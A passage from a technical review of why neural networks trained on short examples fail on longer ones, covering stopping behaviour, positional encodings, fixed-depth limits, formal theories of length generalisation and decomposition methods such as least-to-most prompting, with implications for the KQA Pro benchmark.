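Newman and colleagues went further and removed the end-of-sequence token from training. A network trained this way can't stop by itself, so they tested it with a length oracle. For comparison, they trained the same networks with the token and tested them with and without the oracle. The table gives median accuracy over five runs, in per cent, for an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) and a transformer. Each column is a different split of SCAN, labelled by the length of the longest training output.

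| Network and test | 22 actions | 26 actions | 30 actions | 40 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal | 16 | 61 | 60 | 85 |
| LSTM, with oracle | 18 | 71 | 80 | 95 |
| LSTM, trained without the token, with oracle | 61 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| Transformer, normal | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Transformer, with oracle | 53 | 76 | 78 | 97 |
| Transformer, trained without the token, with oracle | 58 | 82 | 89 | 100 |

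The transformer failed mostly because it stopped in the wrong place. With training outputs of up to 40 actions, its accuracy was 0% when it had to decide where to stop and 97% when the oracle stopped it. For the LSTM on the standard split, supplying the length hardly helped, but leaving the end-of-sequence token out of training raised accuracy to 61%. Learning when to stop evidently affected what the LSTM wrote as well as where it ended.

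The oracle also provides part of the answer, the length of the output. "Jump around left thrice" belongs to the construction missing from SCAN's standard training set, and its output is LTURN JUMP repeated twelve times. A network that just keeps repeating these two actions will be right if the oracle stops it after 24 actions. Newman and colleagues observed that networks trained without the end-of-sequence token succeeded by repeating the last few actions, for example to complete a "thrice".

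SCAN's grammar determines how many test commands this shortcut would get right. Suppose a network handles every familiar phrase correctly but, once it starts the missing construction, repeats it until the oracle ends the output. It would get 2,288 of the 3,920 test commands right, or 58%. For some other commands, such as "jump around left thrice and jump around left", the correct output happens to continue the same pattern to the end, and these would bring the score to 61%. The three best oracle scores on this split are 58%, 60.2% and 61%. The match could be a coincidence, since nobody has published a breakdown by construction. Lake and Baroni's network also scored 22.8% on 48-action commands, where the shortcut would score 12.5%. Still, an oracle score of about 60% is weak evidence that a network knows how to apply "thrice" to a new phrase. The scores at higher cutoffs are more informative,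 because training then includes examples of the construction.

### Length attractors and length manifolds

Newman and colleagues examined how the end-of-sequence token affects an LSTM's hidden state, the list of numbers that serves as its memory. They reduced these numbers to two dimensions and plotted them. On SCAN, the states cluster by next action, and an LSTM trained with the token has an extra cluster for ending the output. Once ending becomes the most probable choice, the hidden state stays in that cluster, even when the oracle makes the network continue. Newman and colleagues call this a length attractor. The network then repeats its last action or writes unrelated ones, such as JUMP for a command that only mentions walking.

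They found a different problem in a bracket-matching task. Its sequences contain two kinds of brackets, as in `( [ ] )`, and whenever a bracket can be closed, the LSTM should favour the correct closing bracket over the other kind. The test sequences were about ten times as long as the training sequences but no more deeply nested.

| Maximum nesting depth | Training length | Test length | Trained with the token (%) | Trained without it (%) |
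|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 60 | 86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 68 | 98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 68 | 96 |

(The score is how often the LSTM clearly prefers the correct closing bracket, averaged over different distances from the opening one. All the networks scored perfectly at training lengths.)

When the network is trained without the end-of-sequence token, its hidden states form a cluster for each combination of open brackets, which is the only information the task requires. Training with the token stretches these clusters out. The states move from one end of a cluster to the other as the sequence goes on, so they also encode position. Newman and colleagues call the stretched clusters length manifolds. On much longer sequences, the states collect at the ends of the clusters or leave them altogether, and they no longer encode which brackets are open.

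Stopping doesn't have to depend on position in this task. Newman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of the LSTMs that had never seen the end-of-sequence token. On the long sequences, it was 92% to 100% accurate at identifying where a sequence could end.

Results on German-to-English translation were inconclusive. Newman and colleagues trained on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 words and tested on longer ones. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. When the oracle chose where each translation ended, leaving the end-of-sequence token out of training changed the score by between −0.22 and +1.32 points. The oracle added about three to five points, little compared with the overall drop in score. After training on sentences of up to 10 words, the LSTM scored about 25 on new short sentences, 1.75 on longer ones,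 and 4.64 on longer ones with the oracle. Newman and colleagues speculate that real sentences contain subtler clues to length, which networks pick up with or without the token.

### How transformers represent position

For each token, a transformer's attention layers score the tokens it can attend to, convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and take a weighted average of those tokens' contents. Attention alone ignores word order, so most transformers add information about position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared the main methods of doing so.

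| Method | How it works | What happens beyond the training lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Each position has its own vector, which training adjusts | The vectors for later positions are untrained |
| Sinusoidal | A formula made of sine and cosine waves gives each position a vector | The formula still works, but the network has no practice with the new vectors |
| Relative, as in T5 | The network learns an adjustment to the attention score for each distance between tokens | All distances above a limit share one adjustment, so it is always a trained one |
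| ALiBi | The attention score falls steadily with distance | Distant tokens get ever lower scores |
| Rotary | The network rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position | Familiar distances work as before, but new distances produce new angles |
| None | A decoder can infer order because each token attends only to earlier ones | The network may infer positions that it never had to handle in training |

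Learned positions fail most abruptly. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a very small transformer to copy the second-to-last token in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned positions, accuracy fell from 100% to about 7% on longer sequences, where guessing would give 5%. Training had never adjusted the vectors for the later positions because no training sequence was long enough to use them. With rotary positions, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens.

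Rotary encoding works because a score depends on the angle between two vectors. If the network rotates one vector by nθ and the other by tθ, the angle between them changes by (n − t)θ, which depends only on how far apart the tokens are. Positions 103 and 105 are therefore treated like positions 3 and 5. But longer sequences also contain more tokens that compete for attention. Singh and colleagues show that the weight on the correct token in a sequence of length L is

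1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

where r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the correct one. If r is 0.01, close to what they found in one experiment, the weight falls from 0.87 at 16 tokens to 0.68 at 48. This weakens the result without any unfamiliar positions. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, describe a related effect. As sequences get longer, the outputs of attention vary less, even in the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B. Rescaling the outputs improved accuracy on long sequences in two lookup tasks.

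Other researchers have found that rotary encoding does badly. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained decoders with 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including SCAN and PCFG SET. On longer test examples, the networks without any position encoding ranked best overall, closely followed by those with T5's relative method. ALiBi was in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, also found that rotary encoding did worst and that networks without position encoding did best, without making the sequences longer. Their networks had to copy tokens after a delay, which was 15 to 25 tokens in training and could be shorter or longer in the test.

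This difference probably explains the conflicting results. In Singh and colleagues' task, the correct token is always the same distance away, and rotary encoding preserves what the network has learned about that distance. Nevermann and Gros changed the distance. Longer programs can also change it, for example when a KoPL function combines the results of two branches and the first began many tokens earlier.

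No method of encoding position is best for every task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers with nine encodings on inputs of up to size 32 and tested them up to size 256. Sinusoidal encoding worked for looking up an item by its number, and relative encodings worked for finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. For brackets of one kind with unlimited nesting, only a network without position encoding succeeded, and only in one of five training runs. A network may therefore score poorly on longer inputs because its encoding doesn't suit the task, even if it could learn the task with another encoding.

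### Position and stopping in the same network

Csordás and colleagues argue that absolute positions, whether learned or sinusoidal, are the main cause of the stopping problem in transformers. A network that receives position numbers can easily learn to stop at a certain number. With relative positions, it is more likely to rely on the command and on what it has already written. Their transformer with relative positions had to stop by itself, and it got every test command right at the 26-action cutoff. Newman and colleagues' best transformer scored 82% there, even with the oracle.

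Relative positions don't always solve the problem. T5 uses them, but its outputs on length splits were still hardly longer than those in training, possibly because a network can compute absolute positions without being given them. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a decoder with no position encoding can do this in its first layer. T5's decoder probably can too, in which case fine-tuning on short outputs could still teach it to stop at a certain position.

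Csordás and colleagues raised accuracy on PCFG SET's productivity split from 50% to 85%, only partly by changing the position encoding. The largest gain, from 50% to 65%, came mainly from making about 237 passes over the training data instead of 25. Using the same weights in every layer then raised accuracy to 78%, and relative positions added the rest.

Longer training can also reduce performance on longer texts. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that, with a standard training method, language models' performance on texts longer than those in training peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced this decline. The results probably differ because the tasks differ, but they make it hard to predict the best time to stop training on short examples.

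An ordinary validation set doesn't help much with this choice. Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of scaling the vectors for words and positions in PCFG SET. The networks scored 92% to 97% on examples like those in training, but 47% to 65% on the productivity split. On COGS, changing only the random seed in the original researchers' code reduced accuracy on the generalisation test to 2.5%. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend a separate validation set for the kind of generalisation being tested. They also advise choosing a model by accuracy rather than loss, because on some datasets both rose together, as the loss on wrong outputs grew faster than the loss on correct ones fell.

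### What this implies for KQA Pro

Cao and colleagues did not report how often BART's programs ended too early, and nobody else seems to have reported it either. There are several reasons to expect fewer such errors than on SCAN.

BART uses learned position vectors, the type that failed most abruptly in Singh and colleagues' experiment. But it has 1,024 of them, and pretraining on long passages trained them far beyond the length of a typical KoPL program. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the effect of such pretraining in a preliminary experiment on three models of over a billion parameters, one each with ALiBi, rotary and no position encoding. After pretraining on sequences of 1,024 tokens, all three performed the same when fine-tuned on much shorter tasks. Untrained positions are therefore unlikely to have caused the KQA Pro drop.

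During fine-tuning, BART could still have learned to end programs too early, but KQA Pro's split gives it a less reliable cue for this than SCAN's does. In SCAN, a 23rd token in training is always the end-of-sequence token. KQA Pro's split probably counts functions, so some training programs will have more tokens than some test programs. Most test programs are also only a few functions longer than the longest in training, so BART has less room to stop too soon.

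KoPL's grammar provides a better cue for when to stop. Asking functions such as `Count` come only at the end of a program, so BART can learn to stop after one of them, or after two for yes-or-no questions. This rule works for programs of any length.

A preference for short programs might therefore show up earlier in the output, as an asking function that comes too soon. Instead of the seven-function program that counts the basketball players drafted by a team with more than 3,000,000 followers, BART might write this:

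`FindAll()` → `FilterNum(social media followers, 3000000, >)` → `QFilterYear(point in time, 2021, =)` → `FilterConcept(basketball team)` → `Count()`

This is a valid program, but it counts teams instead of players. A length oracle could not fix it, because the model's mistake was choosing `Count` as the fifth function, and adding any functions after `Count` would make the program invalid. A low rate of early end-of-sequence tokens would not prove that length had no effect.

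Cao and colleagues used a validation set of long programs, which may have reduced both kinds of error by favouring versions of BART that continued for long enough. If Shaw and colleagues chose T5's settings using only short examples, T5 would not have had this advantage on their length splits.

Researchers could measure early stopping by comparing the number of functions in BART's programs for the long test questions with the number in the reference programs. If BART had learned a length limit, many of its wrong programs would be about as long as the longest training programs, whatever the question required. Researchers should make the same comparison for a parser trained on the random split, since any parser sometimes leaves out a step, and attribute only the additional short programs to the lack of long training examples. Those additional programs would account for part of the three to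 nine points of KQA Pro's accuracy drop that are estimated to come from unseen length.

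## When depth itself is the difficulty

On KQA Pro, BART only writes the program, and separate software runs it. In some other length tests, the network must produce the result itself. Nesting depth can then cause failures even if the network ends its output at the right point and handles every position.

### Translating a program and running it

The example question is "How tall is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of Jennifer?" The last column shows the results in a small invented knowledge base.

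| Function | Words that call for it | Input it needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Find(Jennifer)` | Jennifer | none | Jennifer |
| `Relate(advisor, forward)` | the advisor of | Jennifer | Robert |
| `Relate(teacher, forward)` | the teacher of | Robert | William |
| `Relate(instructor, forward)` | the instructor of | William | Maria |
| `QueryAttr(height)` | How tall is | Maria | 178 cm |

A model can translate the question from end to beginning, turning each phrase into a function. It can write `Relate(teacher, forward)` without knowing who Jennifer's advisor is, and the program stays the same if she changes advisors. When the program runs, though, it has to find Robert before it can look up William, and William before it can look up Maria, because each step uses the previous result.

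Translation isn't always this local. If a question joins two descriptions with "and", the decoder has to write both branches and then the `And` that combines them. A long question can also make it hard to tell which noun a condition belongs to. But this extra work is keeping track of the question, which doesn't require the facts.

KQA Pro, CFQ, GeoQuery and Spider test translation, while SCAN and PCFG SET test execution. On PCFG SET, the network has to output the final string without generating any intermediate ones. The 42-point drop on PCFG SET and the 12.69-point drop on KQA Pro therefore partly measure different abilities.

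### What a fixed number of layers allows

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers. Each layer handles all positions at once, so one result can build on another only in a later layer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) examined how a network uses its layers for chains like the one above. They trained the smallest, 12-layer GPT-2 design on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, and on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", which it had to answer immediately with a name.

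For questions with two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy on new questions. Three relations required 200,000 training questions, and four required two million. With one million, accuracy on four-relation questions was only 6.3%.

To see how the trained network found its answers, Yao and colleagues replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from a question that had a different person at one point in the chain. Changing the first person affected the answer mainly at layer 1, changing the second affected it mainly at layers 2 and 3, and later people mattered in deeper layers. The network looked up the people one after another in successively deeper layers, so a long enough chain would need more layers than the network has.

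They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k relations:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect which tokens the network attends to. It shows that the required depth grows in proportion to k in the worst case, but the bound is very weak. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't rule out a single layer handling a million relations.

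The number of combinations, rather than the bound, probably explains why four relations were so hard to learn, since 20 relations form 160,000 different sequences of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, 20,000 training questions were enough again. A translator can do without most of the extra training questions by learning how to write each relation separately.

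A network of fixed depth can still do some long computations, such as adding up a list of numbers, by working partly in parallel. In a single pass, standard transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count and their size grows only moderately with the input. Evaluating nested true-or-false formulas is probably outside this class.

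A network can avoid this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought or scratchpad. Once it has written that Jennifer's advisor is Robert, its next pass can read "Robert" from the text and do the one remaining lookup. A chain of n lookups then takes n passes, with one lookup in each. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle simulate any computer program, but training on short examples may not produce the weights that do so.

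### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict when training will succeed. They solved tasks by writing programs in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops, and its programs can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic with them, such as finding the middle of the input.

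Their conjecture is that a transformer trained on short examples of a task will probably handle longer ones under three conditions:

- A single transformer can produce the correct next token at every length.
- There is a simple RASP-L program that does the same.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it while failing on longer inputs.

Counting from 2 to 5 meets these conditions. The program reads the last number written, stops if it equals the target, and otherwise writes the next number. The same program works equally well for counting to 500. To test the conjecture, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks.

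| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | near-perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Sort numbers | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy symbols that are all different | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
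| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | none found | fails |
| Add two numbers | none found | no better than chance with five extra tokens |
| Decide whether the number of 1s is even (parity) | none found | no better than chance with five extra tokens |

The two copying tasks differ in difficulty because symbols repeat in only one of them. If all the symbols are different, the network can search the input for the symbol it has just written and write the one after it. If symbols repeat, that symbol may appear in several places, so the network has to keep an exact count of its position.

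Failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists, so the conjecture partly depends on the programmer's skill. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed this weakness in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by using C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs count earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. They proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner trained on long enough inputs will give correct answers on inputs twice as long. They also proved that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers.

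Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tasks included recognising 17 simple formal languages. The transformers succeeded on the 13 for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. These results strongly support the theory, although the researchers used inputs of up to 100 symbols to choose each network's settings. The theorem doesn't give the length of training input required.

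Real training can also differ from idealised training. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) expect a large, randomly initialised transformer to mix many computations, so they doubt that a task is easy to learn just because a short program can solve it.

Newer theory suggests that written steps help less with longer inputs than their theoretical power implies. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that if a task's written steps follow a C-RASP program with a fixed set of tokens, the task is within TC⁰. Beyond TC⁰, the guarantee no longer holds that training on short examples will extend to longer ones, though a network could still manage somewhat longer inputs.

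Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles, copying strings with repeats and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. They overcome the first with signposts, unique markers attached to each position. For the second, the network records changes instead of values. If x starts at 0 and the record contains three changes to 1 and two changes back to 0, then x is now 1. The network can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the latest entry. They prove that, with both methods and an unlimited supply of signposts, written steps can extend to longer inputs for any computable task.

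Kraus and colleagues tested this on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained at lengths of up to 30. Networks that recorded changes could solve parity at length 60, where ordinary written steps failed. Signposts helped the networks evaluate longer Boolean formulas. The team used longer examples to pick the best training runs, so a typical run might do worse.

Changing the network is another option. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) reused the same layers more times for harder problems. Their networks handled longer inputs better than the alternatives they tried.

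### Running longer chains than in training

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of longer inputs from that of longer chains. They fine-tuned three sizes of T5 on short arithmetic problems and tested them on problems with one more expression. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Test problems | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
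|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1, B=2, B=? | A=1, B=2, C=3, C=? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A=1+2, B=2+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4, C=? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A=1+2, B=A+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, C=B+4, C=? | 57.0 | 61.7 | 60.6 |

In the first two rows, the extra expression makes the input longer, but the answer still depends on only one expression. In the last row, the extra expression adds a link to the chain, and accuracy falls about 40 points from its near-perfect level on the training type. Larger models did hardly any better. Even these scores may overstate how often T5 followed the chain, because the problems also used "max" and "min". The maximum of B and 95, for instance, is usually 95 whatever B is.

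Kudo and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar operations. On one such test, T5-XL got 35.9% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 86.9% of problems that involved joining or rearranging strings. The string problems can be solved by copying pieces of the input, whereas arithmetic requires values that are not in the input. A KoPL parser also copies much of its output from the question, so the string result is probably the better guide to KQA Pro. Training T5 to write intermediate steps made little difference to the arithmetic scores.

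Failures of this kind led some researchers to broad conclusions about transformers. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented multi-step problems as graphs whose depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent results. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model was almost perfect on problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, and training it on written-out steps didn't fix this. The same happened with logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

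Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match fragments of familiar computations instead of learning general procedures. Part of their evidence is that correct answers tended to involve fragments that were common in the training data. They also found that wrong steps more often came from correct work on wrong inputs than from a new mistake. But we would expect this second pattern from a model that composes steps properly and makes occasional mistakes, since one early mistake gives wrong inputs to every later step that depends on it.

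The experiments of Dziri and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, and their suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited on such problems looks too strong. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with only 59.5 million parameters to run programs in MicroPy, a small language that can express any computation. The training programs were random and took at most 128 steps. The network then ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication and logic solving, for up to 7,552 steps without any token errors.

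The method makes each step local, so the network never has to follow the whole nested expression in one pass. To evaluate `foo(bar(obj1))`, the network predicts one lookup or replacement at a time. Software applies each change and deletes finished work, so once `bar(obj1)` has a value, only that value remains in the text. Xu and colleagues also designed the training data to cover rare arrangements of unfinished operations, so although the test programs were much longer than the training programs, most of their individual steps were of familiar kinds. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kraus and colleagues, which concerns unlimited lengths and steps that stay in the text.

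### Whether each step becomes less reliable

The compounding calculation for KQA Pro assumed that a model is equally reliable at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each language model received a list of words with a number for each. It was then given one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total.

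Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. When answering directly, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its average accuracy per turn was therefore at most 95.5%, so its reliability must have fallen after the first turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Even when all of those answers were correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was itself a problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on later turns, including the largest, an effect they call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

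Written reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than about six. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in every 9,750 steps. The lengths of these 2025 models' training examples are unknown, so the results show how reliably the models carry out long tasks, but not whether they generalise beyond the lengths in their training.

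### Which limits could affect KQA Pro

The limit on chains of lookups doesn't apply to BART, because it never looks anything up. The part of the program it has already written also works like a set of written steps, so after writing `Relate(advisor, forward)`, it only has to find the next phrase to translate.

BART has to work out the structure of the question, and BART-base has only six encoder layers for this. In a deeply nested question, the model could attach a condition to the wrong noun. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

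BART may also lose its place in the question. Most names and relations in a question differ, so BART can use them to keep track of its position. But a question about someone's father's father repeats a relation, and a long question may contain two years or two conditions of the same kind. BART then faces something like the harder copying task. This might contribute to the 23.30-point drop on qualifier questions, though the theories concern decoders trained from scratch, not pretrained models like BART. Researchers could test this by comparing BART's accuracy on equally long programs with and without repeated functions and arguments.

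Self-conditioning can explain very little of the drop, because it begins only after a first mistake, and on KQA Pro one mistake usually makes the answer wrong anyway. The chance of a first mistake at each step could still rise as the output gets longer. There is little sign of this on the random split, where BART's accuracy hardly changes beyond four hops, but that parser had trained on long programs.

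## Methods that help models reach longer programs

Several methods do much better on longer programs than fine-tuning a network on short ones. Nobody seems to have tried them on KQA Pro's productivity split, so the evidence comes from SCAN, GeoQuery and a few other tasks. They differ mainly in how much they leave to the network. Some show it how to break a problem into parts, while others only reward it for correct answers.

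### Learning an explicit grammar

NQG-T5, the parser of Shaw and colleagues, uses a grammar in which each rule pairs a phrase with a piece of program, and both sides can contain slots. This is one of the rules for SCAN:

"X thrice" → X X X

X can be any phrase the grammar covers, so the rule works for "jump around left thrice" as well as for "jump thrice". The rule can therefore handle the construction that Newman and colleagues found missing from SCAN's length split.

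An algorithm finds the rules by looking for the shortest description of the training data, an approach known as minimum description length. It starts with one rule for every training example, which amounts to memorising them all. It then adds a more general rule if this makes other rules unnecessary and shortens the description, and it repeats this until no such rule is left. The length of a description is

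a × (slots in the rules) + b × (words and program symbols in the rules) − Σ log₂(r / t)

a and b are the numbers of bits needed to encode a slot and a symbol. The sum is over the training examples. For each example, t is the number of ways to apply the rules to the input, and r is the number of those ways that produce the right output. The last term is zero if the rules never produce a wrong output, and grows as they become too permissive.

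Suppose the training data consists of "walk", "jump", "walk thrice" and "jump thrice". Memorising them takes four rules with 14 words and actions in total. The rule for "thrice" replaces the last two, which leaves five words and actions and adds four slots. If each slot counts as much as a word or an action, the description shrinks from 14 units to nine.

The rules can be ambiguous. They allow "jump after walk thrice" to mean either walking three times and then jumping, or doing both three times. A neural network therefore scores the possible ways of applying the rules, and the parser picks the highest-scoring one. If the rules don't cover the input, T5 writes the output instead.

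| Length split | Inputs the grammar covers (%) | Accuracy on those inputs (%) | Grammar alone (%) | T5-Base alone (%) | NQG-T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery | 43.3 | 86.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| Spider | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

The GeoQuery figures imply that T5 alone gets about 56% of the covered questions right, well below the grammar's 86%. It gets only about 26% of the uncovered questions right. So the grammar is reliable on the longer programs it covers, but it leaves many questions uncovered.

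The grammar's rules never apply on Spider. A single phrase in a question can affect several separate parts of an SQL query, and the grammar can only pair a phrase with pieces of program in a fixed pattern. Most of the rules the algorithm found for Spider just replace a table name, column name or value with a slot.

KoPL would probably suit such a grammar better than SQL. The program for "the father of X" is the program for X followed by `Relate(father, forward)`, so the phrase corresponds to one unbroken stretch of program. But the rules need exact wording, and KQA Pro's crowdworkers could express the same relation in many ways. A longer question also contains more phrases, and the grammar fails if any of them lacks a rule.

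Symbolic systems solved SCAN's length split before NQG-T5, and *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes several of them. In Chen and colleagues' neural-symbolic stack machine (2020), a network chooses operations and ordinary software carries them out, so the system can translate the parts of a command separately and then join them. Liu and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together, one to find a command's structure and the other to work out the rules. Nye and colleagues' system (2020) inferred SCAN's grammar. All three reached 100% accuracy on the split, but as Shaw and colleagues point out, their developers evaluated them only on synthetic tasks. Nye and colleagues' system also needed a hand-made grammar resembling the training data.

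Two networks designed for SCAN, neither with symbolic components, did far worse on the length split. They scored 91.0% and 98.8% on the "jump" split but only 15.2% and 20.3% on the length split, where the missing construction probably lowered their scores.

### Solving the easier parts first

Least-to-most prompting needs no training. Zhou and colleagues gave a language model eight examples of how to split a SCAN command into simpler ones, and 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. The model splits a new command, then translates the pieces from simplest to hardest. Each answer stays in the prompt, so the model can build the next one from it. Here is how this works for a command from the length split's test set:

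| Piece | Answer |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN + JUMP |
| jump around left | (LTURN + JUMP) × 4 |
| jump around left twice | (LTURN + JUMP) × 4 × 2 |
| walk opposite right | RTURN × 2 + WALK |
| walk opposite right thrice | (RTURN × 2 + WALK) × 3 |

The full answer joins the third and fifth rows, and a script expands it into 25 actions.

Using this method, code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, got 99.7% of the length split right. It scored 16.2% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the same 14 translation examples, including their reasoning and short notation, but no splitting step. The short notation removes most of the need to count and to stop at the right place, but the model evidently needed the splitting too. In seven of its 13 errors with the full method, the model treated "after" as "and", and in the other six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around".

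This result is not directly comparable with those of networks that train on short commands, because one of the splitting examples comes from the test set. The example, "look around right thrice and walk", takes 25 actions and contains the construction missing from the training set. It shows only how to split the command, not which actions it needs, but a network trained on the standard split gets no such hint.

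Zhou and colleagues also asked the model to join the last letters of the words in a list, after showing it two worked examples, one with two words and one with three. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning from scratch for each list | 84.2 | 50.2 | 31.8 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 83.0 | 74.0 |

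As the input grows from four to twelve words, each extra word reduces accuracy by about 11% (relative) when the model reasons from scratch, and by about 3% with least-to-most prompting. Most errors with least-to-most prompting come from dropping or repeating a letter when joining the letters, rather than from picking the wrong one.

Splitting a problem is harder when it isn't clear where its parts are. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy only from 39.07% to 45.23% on problems with at least five steps. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had got wrong once a person split them up. They also found that examples of how to split one kind of task are little help with another.

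*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addresses further difficulties with questions about a knowledge base. A dozen examples can't cover all the relations in CFQ, and a phrase can't always be translated by itself, because the right translation can depend on the rest of the question. In one CFQ question, "a art director" becomes a relation between a person and a film, while in another it describes what kind of person someone is.

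Their version has three steps. The model first parses the question into a grammatical tree through a series of prompts. Software then picks examples from a small pool that together cover as much of the tree as possible. Finally, the model translates a sequence of simpler questions, each a complete sentence, working up to the original. For the question "What was produced by an art director that M1 and M2 employed?", one of the simpler questions is "What was produced by an art director?"

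Drozdov and colleagues' prompting method scored 95% on CFQ's MCD splits with a pool of 1,000 examples, about 1% of the training data. The best earlier system had scored below 91%. The method also scored 99.2% on COGS. Neither result comes from a pure length split, but COGS includes sentences with up to twelve nested "that" clauses. To handle these, the researchers applied the same prompt repeatedly, removing the outermost clause each time. They had supplied the recursion themselves, so the model only had to recognise one clause at a time.

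Splitting questions into parts could help with KQA Pro in the same way. Its questions resemble CFQ's more than SCAN's, but their wording is less regular, so finding the parts would probably be the hardest step.

### Running each line before writing the next

In programming by example, the system gets a few inputs with their outputs instead of a question, and has to find a program that turns each input into its output. DeepCoder is a dataset of such tasks on lists of numbers. In its length split, the training programs have one to four lines and the test programs have five.

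Shi, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis*, tried to make the network itself divide programs into parts. They marked the boundaries between parts in the training programs and restricted the decoder's attention so that it wrote each part largely independently of the others. They trained on programs with up to six parts and tested on programs with seven to ten, using the string-editing tasks of RobustFill and a version of SCAN with more than one "and" or "after". The method helped on some of their generalisation tests but not others, and helped more on SCAN than on RobustFill.

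Their next system, *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023), also runs each part. Suppose the program has to turn [5, 3, −4] into [9, 16, 25]. One network predicts a useful intermediate result, such as [25, 9, 16]. Another writes a line of code to produce it, in this case by squaring every number. The system runs that line, and the remaining task is simpler because [25, 9, 16] only needs sorting to become [9, 16, 25]. It stops once the output is correct.

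Writing a program one line at a time makes a longer task more like the ones in training. After one correct line, a five-line task has four lines left, a length the networks were trained on. Only the first line has to be written with more lines remaining than in training.

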